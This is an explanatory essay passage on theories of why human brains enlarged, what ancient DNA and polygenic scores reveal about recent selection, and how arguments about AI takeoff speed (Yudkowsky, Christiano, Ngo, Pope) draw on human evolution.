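A model's fit is evidence for it only to the extent that its rivals fit worse. Suppose an ecological model and a cultural model each have an 80 per cent chance of producing something close to a human brain and body. If the ecological model then produces the right sizes, the odds between the two don't change. If the cultural model had only a 20 per cent chance, the same success would multiply the odds in favour of ecology by four. Most of the verbal theories don't yet have a model that predicts brain size in grams, so no one can make this comparison for them.

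Explanations are also harder to test because only one human species survives. In a regression across primates, humans appear as a single point far from the line, and any trait that only humans have, such as cooking, language or throwing spears, would account for that point perfectly. A pressure that enlarged monkeys' brains may also have played no part in enlarging ours.

Extinct hominins provide a little evidence, because brains grew larger separately in several branches of *Homo*, but those branches inherited much from the same ancestors and so are not independent tests. Gavrilets cites a study of hominin skulls by Bailey and Geary (2009), in which brain volume varied somewhat with climate and parasites and much more with population density. This could mean that competition between people selected for intelligence, or equally that more intelligent hominins found more food and so could live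 closer together.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles want to test models against childhood as well as adulthood, because two models that predict the same adult brain may predict different growth. Their model predicts that *Homo habilis* reached adult brain size at two or three years old, *Homo erectus* at seven or eight, and Neanderthals and modern humans after twelve. A few well-preserved skulls of *Homo habilis* children whose brains were still growing at six would be strong evidence against the model. A faster method has cut the time for each run from three or four days to about three or four minutes, so researchers could now compare thousands of versions, though nobody has yet done so systematically.

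The most informative comparison would come from a single model that includes all the rival causes. It would let skill affect survival as well as food, let groups destroy each other and let children learn from many adults. If the share of ecological challenges stayed near 60 per cent, the ecological explanation would be much stronger. If it fell to 20 per cent, the original figure would have been a result of what the earlier model left out.

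Experiments can at least show that a proposed cause works. In one, researchers bred guppies for large or small brains, and after two generations the two lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size. Females from the large-brained line also did better on a test of number. Researchers could then keep such fish in large or small groups, or with food that is easy or hard to find, and see where the large-brained ones leave more young. This would show which pressures can enlarge guppy brains, but not which of them enlarged human brains.

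## Can DNA show which mental traits were selected?

Selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer, which leaves evidence in DNA that skulls and stone tools do not preserve. How long this evidence lasts depends on the kind of change. When a new mutation is very useful, it spreads fast and carries the neighbouring DNA with it, so for a while most people share the same long stretch of DNA around the mutation. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. The pattern fades as each generation reshuffles the DNA and adds new mutations. Mixing between populations can also hide it, as *Understanding natural selection in Holocene Europe using multi-locus genotype identity scans* points out. Scans of living people's DNA therefore mostly detect recent selection.

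A trait that depends on thousands of variants can change without any sweep. Suppose 1,000 variants each raise a trait by β, and each makes up half of the gene copies at its site. The standard deviation of people's totals is β × √(1,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 22.4β. If selection raises every variant from 50 to 51.1 per cent, the average total rises by 1,000 × 2 × 0.011 × β = 22β, or about one standard deviation. A shift of 1.1 percentage points at a single site would not be evidence of selection by itself, because migration and chance often cause larger shifts.

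### Brain genes and the deep past

To find much older selection, geneticists compare species. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed for a very long time in other mammals but changed quickly on the human line. For example, a stretch of 100 letters might differ in one place between mice and chimpanzees but in ten between chimpanzees and humans. Most of these regions lie outside genes, and many seem to control when genes are active, including in the developing brain.

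Selection is the obvious explanation for such a burst of change, but there are others. The stretch may have lost its function, so mutations in it no longer did harm. Cells also repair DNA with a slight bias that can spread certain letters whether or not they are useful. The comparison also doesn't date the changes, which could have happened at any time in the six or seven million years since the split from chimpanzees.

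Our ancestors also gained new genes. Tynianskaia and Heide (2024), in *Human-specific genetic hallmarks in neocortical development*, review genetic changes that affect progenitor cells, the dividing cells that produce the brain's neurons. Well-known examples are ARHGAP11B and the NOTCH2NL genes, which arose as partial copies of older genes and increase the number of progenitor cells in laboratory experiments. Neanderthals had these genes too, so the genes may help explain why hominin brains grew but not how we differ from Neanderthals. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* uses the term "modern human-specific" for changes that came after our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals.

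The gene TKTL1 contains a change of this later sort. In nearly everyone alive today, its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) compared the two versions in animals and in brain organoids, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The modern version led to more basal radial glia, progenitor cells that produce many neurons. When the team disrupted TKTL1 in human fetal brain tissue, the number of these cells fell. The team suggested that modern humans grew more neurons in the frontal lobe than Neanderthals did, although the two groups had brains of about the same size.

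Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) objected in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* that some living people have the supposedly Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023) replied in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* that this was already known. They said they had shown an effect on the developing brain, and that whether it had later consequences was a separate question.

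Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, looked for those consequences in about 450,000 people whose DNA is in the UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers. They found 62 people with the archaic version of TKTL1. Sixteen were men, who had no modern copy to compensate because the gene is on the X chromosome. Five carriers, four of them men, had usable brain scans. The surface area and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for other people. The team also compared the qualifications of nine male carriers with those of other men, and four of the nine had a degree.

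Five scans count against the large effect that the laboratory results had suggested, but they can't rule out a small one, and a growing brain might make up for an early shortage of neurons. Molz and colleagues also checked 37 other protein changes that researchers had believed all living people share. They found people with the archaic version at 17 of these sites, which leaves fewer changes that could define our species.

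The evidence about language is weaker still. Mice with the modern human version of another gene, NOVA1, make slightly different calls, and the researchers who bred them suggested that this genetic change was a major driver of language evolution. Molz and colleagues say any link to speech will remain speculative until someone tests the speech of people with the older version of the gene.

Even a confirmed effect on neurons would not show why a variant spread. Extra neurons in the frontal lobe might have helped people to plan a hunt, deceive a rival or learn from a teacher, and the organoids would look the same in each case. Selection may also have acted on a different effect from the one researchers measure. *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026) describes a variant carried by about 20 per cent of people with European ancestry. It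 is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, which processes vision, and with a risk of schizophrenia up to nearly 10 per cent lower. If selection favoured this variant, the reason could be either of these effects or something else.

### Measuring selection in ancient DNA

Geneticists can use DNA from old skeletons to measure how common a variant was at different dates, instead of inferring it from living people. This has already corrected some mistakes. DNA from living people had suggested strong selection on genes for processing fatty acids in Native Americans, but *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* reports that ancient DNA showed this was largely an artefact.

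The largest study comes from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, which posted a first version in 2024. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them with new data, and 6,438 modern people. The ancient samples span 18,000 years. The main difficulty is migration. If farmers with a certain variant replace hunters without it, the variant becomes common even if it is useless.

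The team therefore used the genetic similarity between all the individuals to predict how common each variant should be in each person's population. It then asked whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. In simplified form, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + st + g

Here p is the variant's frequency, α is a constant, t is time in units of two generations (58 years), and g is the deviation expected from ancestry and chance. The selection coefficient, s, is roughly the reproductive advantage of people with two copies of the variant over people with none. If s is clearly different from zero, the variant rose or fell more consistently than population history can explain.

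The team found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 per cent likely, compared with 21 in a 2024 study. The median strength of selection was 0.86 per cent. At that strength, a variant carried on 10 per cent of gene copies would reach about 33 per cent after 10,000 years. Directional selection still caused only about 2 per cent of all changes in variant frequency. Results in this field can also be unreliable. Of the 38 significant locations that earlier studies had reported outside one complicated group of immune genes, 20 did not pass the new test.

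Many of the strongest cases involve immunity and blood. Variants known to affect psychiatric conditions or behaviour were no more common among the selected variants than expected by chance. If selection changed mental traits in this period, it did so mainly through small shifts at many sites, which are much harder to detect.

### Why polygenic scores can mislead

Researchers look for such shifts using polygenic scores. They compare the DNA of many living people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. They then multiply each estimate by the number of copies of that variant a person has, and add up the results. In *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*, a score built from 3,198 variants accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in height among British volunteers, and people one standard deviation higher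 on the score were about 5.2 cm taller.

Height also provides the best-known warning. Several studies had reported that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. Their estimates of how genetic variants affect height came from many separate samples across Europe, and the researchers had not fully corrected for ancestry. Suppose northerners are taller only because of diet. Any variant that is more common in the north will then seem to increase height slightly. A score that adds up thousands of these errors will be higher in the north, and the difference will look like the result of selection.

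Most of the evidence for selection on height disappeared when Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) used estimates from a more uniform sample in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* reached much the same conclusion, though it still found a small signal of selection within Britain among the variants most strongly linked to height. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of steppe herder ancestry rather than selection.

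Scores are even less reliable for people who lived thousands of years ago. The variants in a score are often only markers that living people tend to inherit together with the variant that affects the trait, and in an ancient population the marker may have accompanied a different variant (Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*). The trait may also depend on surroundings. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom could raise the score for schooling, but nobody knows how it affected a child who herded goats.

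### Did selection change minds after farming began?

Akbari and colleagues applied 563 sets of estimates to their ancient samples. The table shows some of the changes that passed all three of their statistical tests. Each has a standard error of about 0.1.

| What the score predicts in living people | Change in the average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 |
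| Higher household income | +1.12 |
| Higher intelligence-test results | +0.74 |
| More years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| More body fat | −1.04 |

The team checked for the problem that had arisen with height. Its data showed an extremely strong trend in the height score, which disappeared when the team corrected for ancestry. The team also repeated the schooling test with estimates from East Asia and still found an increase, which hidden differences between European populations could not have produced.

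Another check used family studies. Siblings have the same ancestors, and chance determines which variants each one inherits, so comparisons within families avoid the main error behind the height findings. The schooling score also rose in this test, but the evidence was weak, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.029. Together, the checks make it fairly likely that selection changed the frequency of many variants associated with schooling today.

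These results do not show which traits selection favoured. The team split the schooling estimates into cognitive and non-cognitive parts and found that both rose, with no significant difference between them. It found no change in the score for brain volume. The variants linked to schooling, income and test results also overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection might therefore have acted on how people's bodies handled a farming diet, and the change in the cognitive scores could be a by-product.

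Some readers ignored these problems. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that one commentator responded to the first version of the study by claiming that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. The research team does not make this claim. *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, published by the Broad Institute, to which Reich belongs, explicitly denies that the results mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. A study of change within one region also cannot show that its people differ from others in ability. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, by Barton, Rohland and colleagues, applied the laboratory's approach to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia, and Hawks describes the pattern there as similar.

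Hawks accepts that selection sped up, as he and others had argued in 2007 from the DNA of living people, but he considers the work on polygenic scores the most controversial part of the new study. He also notes that the model assumes constant selection, so it probably missed cases where selection changed direction. There is good evidence that such changes happened. One variant of the gene TYK2, which makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to 9 per cent between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell to 3 per cent.

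The scores can't have changed at a constant rate for long either. At 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, the score for test results would have risen by 22 standard deviations since the first *Homo sapiens*, which is implausible. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection lowered the schooling score during the last century. If pressures also reversed this often in the Pleistocene, today's genes reflect an average of many episodes of selection in opposing directions.

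Zimmer (2026), in *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds*, notes that some researchers think evolution has hardly changed humans in the past 10,000 years. This is now very hard to defend for the immune system and skin colour. For the mind, it depends on what "hardly changed" means. Selection probably changed the frequency of many variants that affect the brain. But these were small shifts in variation that mostly existed already, so they are compatible with the view that the main human drives and abilities are older than farming. None of the 12 traits that Akbari and colleagues single out is a measure of kindness, curiosity or the desire for status.

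Ancient DNA is also scarcest where it would be most useful for explaining human intelligence. The large samples come from roughly the last 10,000 years, but brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago. DNA survives poorly in hot climates, so it will be difficult to study Africa, where our species arose, in the same way. Reich considers the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, and he accepts that researchers may never recover human DNA from it.

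## Do arguments about the speed of AI progress depend on why humans became intelligent?

After the human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago, our ancestors' brains became three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans later built cities and rockets. Some writers expect AI's abilities to rise as steeply during takeoff. Whether human history supports this expectation depends partly on why humans became intelligent.

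Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is an early version of the argument. Two imaginary observers have watched the universe until humans arrived, but have never seen an intelligence. The Skeptic doubts that brains will ever design things much faster than natural selection does, because nothing in history has. The Believer expects them to be about a thousand times faster, and points out that brains have been growing steadily, which would be odd if larger brains had stopped being useful. The Skeptic attributes the growth to sexual selection. When a reader called the dialogue a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed, and said that if the dialogue proved anything, the debate would already be over.

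Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) made the case in more detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much further improvement each improvement in an AI would make possible, and compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, it would have taken a tenth of a second. An AI's self-improvement would die out if the corresponding figure were below one, and could be explosive if it were well above one and each round of improvement were short. Nobody could calculate the figure for an AI, so he looked for evidence in human evolution.

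### What growing brains imply

The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, which could instead go to muscles or the immune system. Yudkowsky reasons that in a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy adds about the same amount to fitness wherever the body uses it, because otherwise selection would favour using it elsewhere. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking has little value, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the old work with less energy.

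Hominin brains grew instead. He concludes that as brains became better organised, extra brain tissue became more valuable, so the fitness returns on thinking can't have diminished sharply. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution against sceptics who think that each equal gain in intelligence will take exponentially more computing hardware, since the human line did not need a brain a hundred times as large as an ape's. We can see this by comparing the skulls of living chimpanzees and people, whatever the selection pressure was. But besides gaining brain tissue, humans became far more numerous and could pass on knowledge through speech and writing. He accepts that the more of the moon landing we credit to writing, the less we can credit to better individual brains, and that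 language may have been a one-time gain.

### Cheaper brains and larger prizes

The inference from growth to undiminished returns needs a stable price for brain tissue. A made-up formula shows why. Let the fitness benefit of a brain of b millilitres be a × ln b, so that every doubling in size adds the same amount. This is a steeply diminishing return. If each millilitre costs c, selection enlarges the brain until the next millilitre costs as much as it adds:

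a/b = c, so b = a/c

If the value of thinking is a = 40 and the burden of each millilitre of brain is c = 0.1, the brain settles at 400 ml, about the size of a chimpanzee's. It will grow to 1,600 ml if thinking becomes four times as valuable (a = 160) or if the burden falls to a quarter (c = 0.025). In the second case, the last millilitre adds only a quarter as much benefit as it did at 400 ml. The skulls would look the same in both cases. Cooking, a smaller gut or help with feeding children could each have reduced the burden, though nobody knows by how much, and the extra tissue must still have had some benefit.

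The argument also depends on knowing the selection pressure. Yudkowsky distinguishes the extra thinking that a larger brain makes possible from the extra children that better thinking leads to. AI developers care about the thinking, but selection acts on the number of children. Suppose that people who solve problems 1 per cent better get 1 per cent more food, but have 10 per cent more children because everyone wants the cleverest partner. Judging the value of problem-solving by the number of children would then overestimate it tenfold.

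He accepts that sexual selection could inflate the evidence in this way, and says we should discount the evidence to the extent that it occurred. The same discount should apply to contests between rivals or groups, where a slightly cleverer side can win everything. The discount applies much less if brains grew because they helped people find food or cope with droughts.

Yudkowsky also argues from timing. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, the later stage should have taken far longer. One objection is that selection on brains probably became stronger, so the later stage may contain more selection than its length suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably strengthened, so steady returns to selection would be enough to explain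 the faster growth.

He argues that the returns could not have fallen far, because selection can hardly spread a mutation that adds little to fitness. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, it has a 0.2 per cent chance and takes about 26,000 generations, or about 650,000 years.

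This limit is less strict than it appears because the formula describes new mutations one at a time, whereas thousands of variants, many already common, affect traits such as height and test results today. A common variant has already survived the risky early generations. Selection on it outweighs chance if s is well above 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>), which is 0.005 per cent for an effective population size of 10,000. The advantage of a typical variant could therefore have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and intelligence would still have grown, though more slowly.

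He also argues that diminishing returns should have let other species catch up. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but only one has complex language. However, humans may have prevented any competition. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that our species drove all other hominins to extinction and is firmly the dominant toolmaker. The survival of only one hominin species therefore does not show how close the others had come to catching up.

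### Christiano's reply: selection changed its target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2018 that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on technology, science or the ability to build up culture. A few simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at these things, but selection would not favour the changes if they hardly affected how many young a chimpanzee had. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits Christiano with the argument and Richard Ngo with its name.

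Natural selection also can't favor traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from the knowledge they pass on. Once conditions changed so that the abilities behind that knowledge helped individuals reproduce, those abilities could rise quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily rather than jump after a long delay. He has also said that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably do better at them than people do.

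One participant in the debate compared this to a physicist who starts studying abstract algebra because a research problem requires it. She learns it fast because she has spent years on related mathematics. Someone who tracked only her algebra would see a sudden jump, although her progress in physics, her actual focus, had been steady.

The argument works only if selection for whatever makes humans powerful was weak until late in evolution. Herrmann's experiment fits this, since small children did much better than chimpanzees at learning from others but not at physical tasks. The evidence that primates vary in a broad mental ability fits less well, because that ability was presumably useful long before hominins existed. Christiano could reply that selection for a somewhat cleverer monkey is still very different from selection for a scientist.

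### How likely is an oversight?

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) splits Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and Ngo put the probability at 50 per cent. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and he put that at 30 per cent. He called the whole discussion speculative.

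His answer about chimpanzees depends on why other animals have so little culture. He considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

- cultural skills are not much use without near-human abilities of other kinds (40 per cent);
- they would be useful, but selection does not favour them directly (45 per cent);
- they are too complex to evolve without those other abilities (15 per cent).

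Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's account well. In its favour, language requires both a speaker and a listener who can trust the speaker. But Ngo notes that many kinds of altruism overcame similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives.

The explanation about usefulness would allow a sudden rise even under constant selection. For instance, raising the accuracy of copying from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average number of learners a skill passes through, from 10 to 20. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to teach than others, as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so skills will start to last one after another as copying improves, and the number that last may grow smoothly. Ngo replied that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

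Ngo points out that AI developers also overlook good ideas. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, so its eventual discovery can have a larger effect. For example, suppose an idea doubles what each unit of computing power achieves. Discovering it when there is one unit adds one unit's worth of results, while discovering it when there are a hundred adds a hundred units' worth.

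Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, which is easy to score, and the model gained many other skills in the process. If useful skills emerge as a side effect of training for something else, AI development resembles evolution more than Christiano allows.

Another commenter thought Ngo's numbers should have changed his mind more. Christiano's argument seems to work only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the questions are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent, which leaves 85 per cent for Yudkowsky's side. Ngo replied that he was several levels deep into one argument among many, and had become less sure at each level that he was asking the right question. That is a good reason not to take the 85 per cent literally.

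The chimpanzee question is also ambiguous, since some readers thought a yes would support a fast takeoff. Ngo explained that "simple" meant changes that about 100,000 years (4,000 generations) of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce. With a heritability of 0.25, even a tenth of the median selection gradient in other species (0.016 instead of 0.16) would shift a trait by 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.016 = 16 standard deviations, if genetic variation lasted. This is more than the brain grew in all of *Homo*'s evolution. There was plenty of time, so the open question is whether each small step towards culture would have improved on the last.

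A sharper objection, made alongside the physicist comparison, is that Ngo's question about developers misses Christiano's point. Christiano's argument depends on what developers select for, not on how skilfully they search, and even developers as bad as evolution at finding improvements would still select for usefulness. This seems right about Christiano's logic. GPT-3 shows that developers select for usefulness less directly than he assumed, although they do decide which trained systems to keep and sell.

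### Learning that outlasts a lifetime

Pope thinks human capabilities jumped because culture let people keep some of what each generation learned, which had previously been lost when that generation died. AI training, in Pope's view, doesn't have this bottleneck.

He illustrates the effect with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody can measure. But the conclusion has a wide margin for error, because culture would still be faster than genes unless the surviving share were as low as about one part in a billion.

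AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but Pope says that each one uses far more computing power than its predecessor, so there is little to gain from reusing the old effort. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 11 per cent as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). If each uses only twice as much, the total reaches 100 per cent, so reusing all the earlier effort would only double the total behind the newest model, a tiny gain compared with a factor of 100,000.

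The argument requires very little knowledge of the Pleistocene. It doesn't matter whether brains grew because of fruit, rivals or climate, as long as culture produced the later jump in human abilities. Pope also claims that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly until that jump, but fossils can't confirm this.

A more serious difficulty is that present AI systems have a similar bottleneck. What a language model works out during a conversation does not ordinarily change the model. Developers can save the results and train on them later, so only part of this work is lost. But a system that kept learning from its own work might still improve abruptly.

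Steve Byrnes, whose division between inner and outer algorithms Pope builds on, argued in 2021 that programmers will probably write the learning algorithm themselves, much as the genome specifies how a brain learns. Training an AI would then correspond to a single human lifetime, not to the history of a species. In a 2025 review he still considered evolution a poor analogy but accepted part of the conclusion that others had drawn from it. People developed science and technology without an outside teacher, by coming up with ideas and working out which ones made sense. If an AI could learn in the same open-ended way, its abilities could go well beyond its original training. Studies of living people and AI systems can test this claim because it is about a kind of learning.

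Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance because weaker versions already exist.

### Which explanation would help which side?

The leading explanations of human intelligence have different consequences for these arguments.

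| If brains grew mainly because | Then selection | Consequence for the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning solved many practical problems | rewarded general ability for a long time | the best case for Yudkowsky |
| rivals, enemy groups or choosy mates rewarded cleverness | gave large prizes for small advantages | weakens his inference from fitness to ability |
| cooking or help with children made brains cheaper | could have enlarged brains without any new reward for thinking | weakens his inference, but gives Christiano no change of target either |
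| unstable climates rewarded flexible behaviour | changed when the surroundings did | supports Christiano |
| people learned more and more from each other | rewarded learning once there was enough to learn | supports Christiano and Pope, unless copying has a sharp threshold |

Culture is the hardest case because it might have made intelligence either more valuable or less necessary. Whiten (2017) raises this paradox in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* If people who can copy a good spear have less need to invent one, human power could rise while individual ability stays the same or falls. Human brains appear to have shrunk in recent millennia, which would fit this. An AI forecast based on the rise in human power would then apply to whole populations of systems that share knowledge, and would be of little use for predicting the abilities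 of any single system.

Supporters of the cultural account also have to explain why general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared together. A feedback loop between them could explain this, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate. Children's talent for absorbing knowledge may be a result of living with culture rather than what started it, just as chihuahuas are harmless because people bred them that way, long after the domestication of wolves began.

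### How long evolution took, and how lucky it was

Forecasters have also used evolution to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, rather than how fast it will improve. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons, in a program that runs for one year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (Multiplying their listed figures gives a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

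In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom thought engineers could produce human-level intelligence far more efficiently than evolution did, but they could not say whether this would take 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, which an engineer could ignore.

Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. She estimated the total computation in animal brains over evolutionary history at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. Spread over a year, this is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second, within Shulman and Bostrom's range. Another anchor was the computation in one human lifetime, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the largest training runs had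 roughly reached by the end of 2021. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, so together they hardly narrow down the date.

Human evolution also does not prove that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and explain that philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

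They use the example of a coin toss that decides whether God creates 10 people (heads) or 1,000 (tails), each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of rooms 1 to 10. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Everyone is in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, compared with 1 per cent of people if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number, which then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the final odds are even.

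The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Without that assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, and we have to look at events outside our own ancestry. Octopuses and crows evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us, which is evidence that those abilities are not extremely difficult to evolve, at least from the ancestor they share with us. This evidence doesn't show that the last steps to human intelligence are easy.

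Yudkowsky argues that this kind of luck is unlikely to have occurred within the human line. If thousands of burglars each had five hours to open five locks, and each lock took at least ten hours on average, the few who succeeded would tend to have opened the locks at widely spaced times, however much the locks differed in difficulty. By the same reasoning, extremely improbable steps in evolution should lie far apart in the Earth's history, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*. The origin of life or of complex cells is a better candidate.

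In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any such steps. They proposed that events that seem unlikely could not happen until the Earth's surface became suitable, for instance when there was enough oxygen, and then happened without extraordinary luck. If they are right, the timing of these events reflects the planet's chemistry more than the difficulty of designing a mind. Either way, these arguments concern how often intelligence evolves. They are almost no help in predicting whether an AI that is already fairly capable will improve over months or decades.

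### Measuring AI directly

Nobody in 2008 could plot the general ability of AI systems over time, so evolution was one of the few sources of evidence about how fast AI might progress. Now Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a capabilities index and tracks it across generations of models. Pope cites OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is direct evidence that at least some abilities rise predictably with scale, and it does not depend on any theory about hominins.

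Such measurements are better evidence than fossil skulls of how fast AI is improving now. They are less useful for predicting a process that has barely begun, such as AI systems doing most AI research, because a trend is a poor guide to what will happen when its causes change. The index also depends on which tests go into it, so average scores could rise smoothly even if AI systems suddenly gained an ability that none of the tests measures.

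Farming, writing and industry all arrived after human brains had stopped growing. An observer with a good measure of individual ability might have seen nothing unusual just before humans began to transform the planet. This is a reason to measure what groups of AI systems can achieve together and how much of what one system learns reaches the others, as well as how well each model does on a test.
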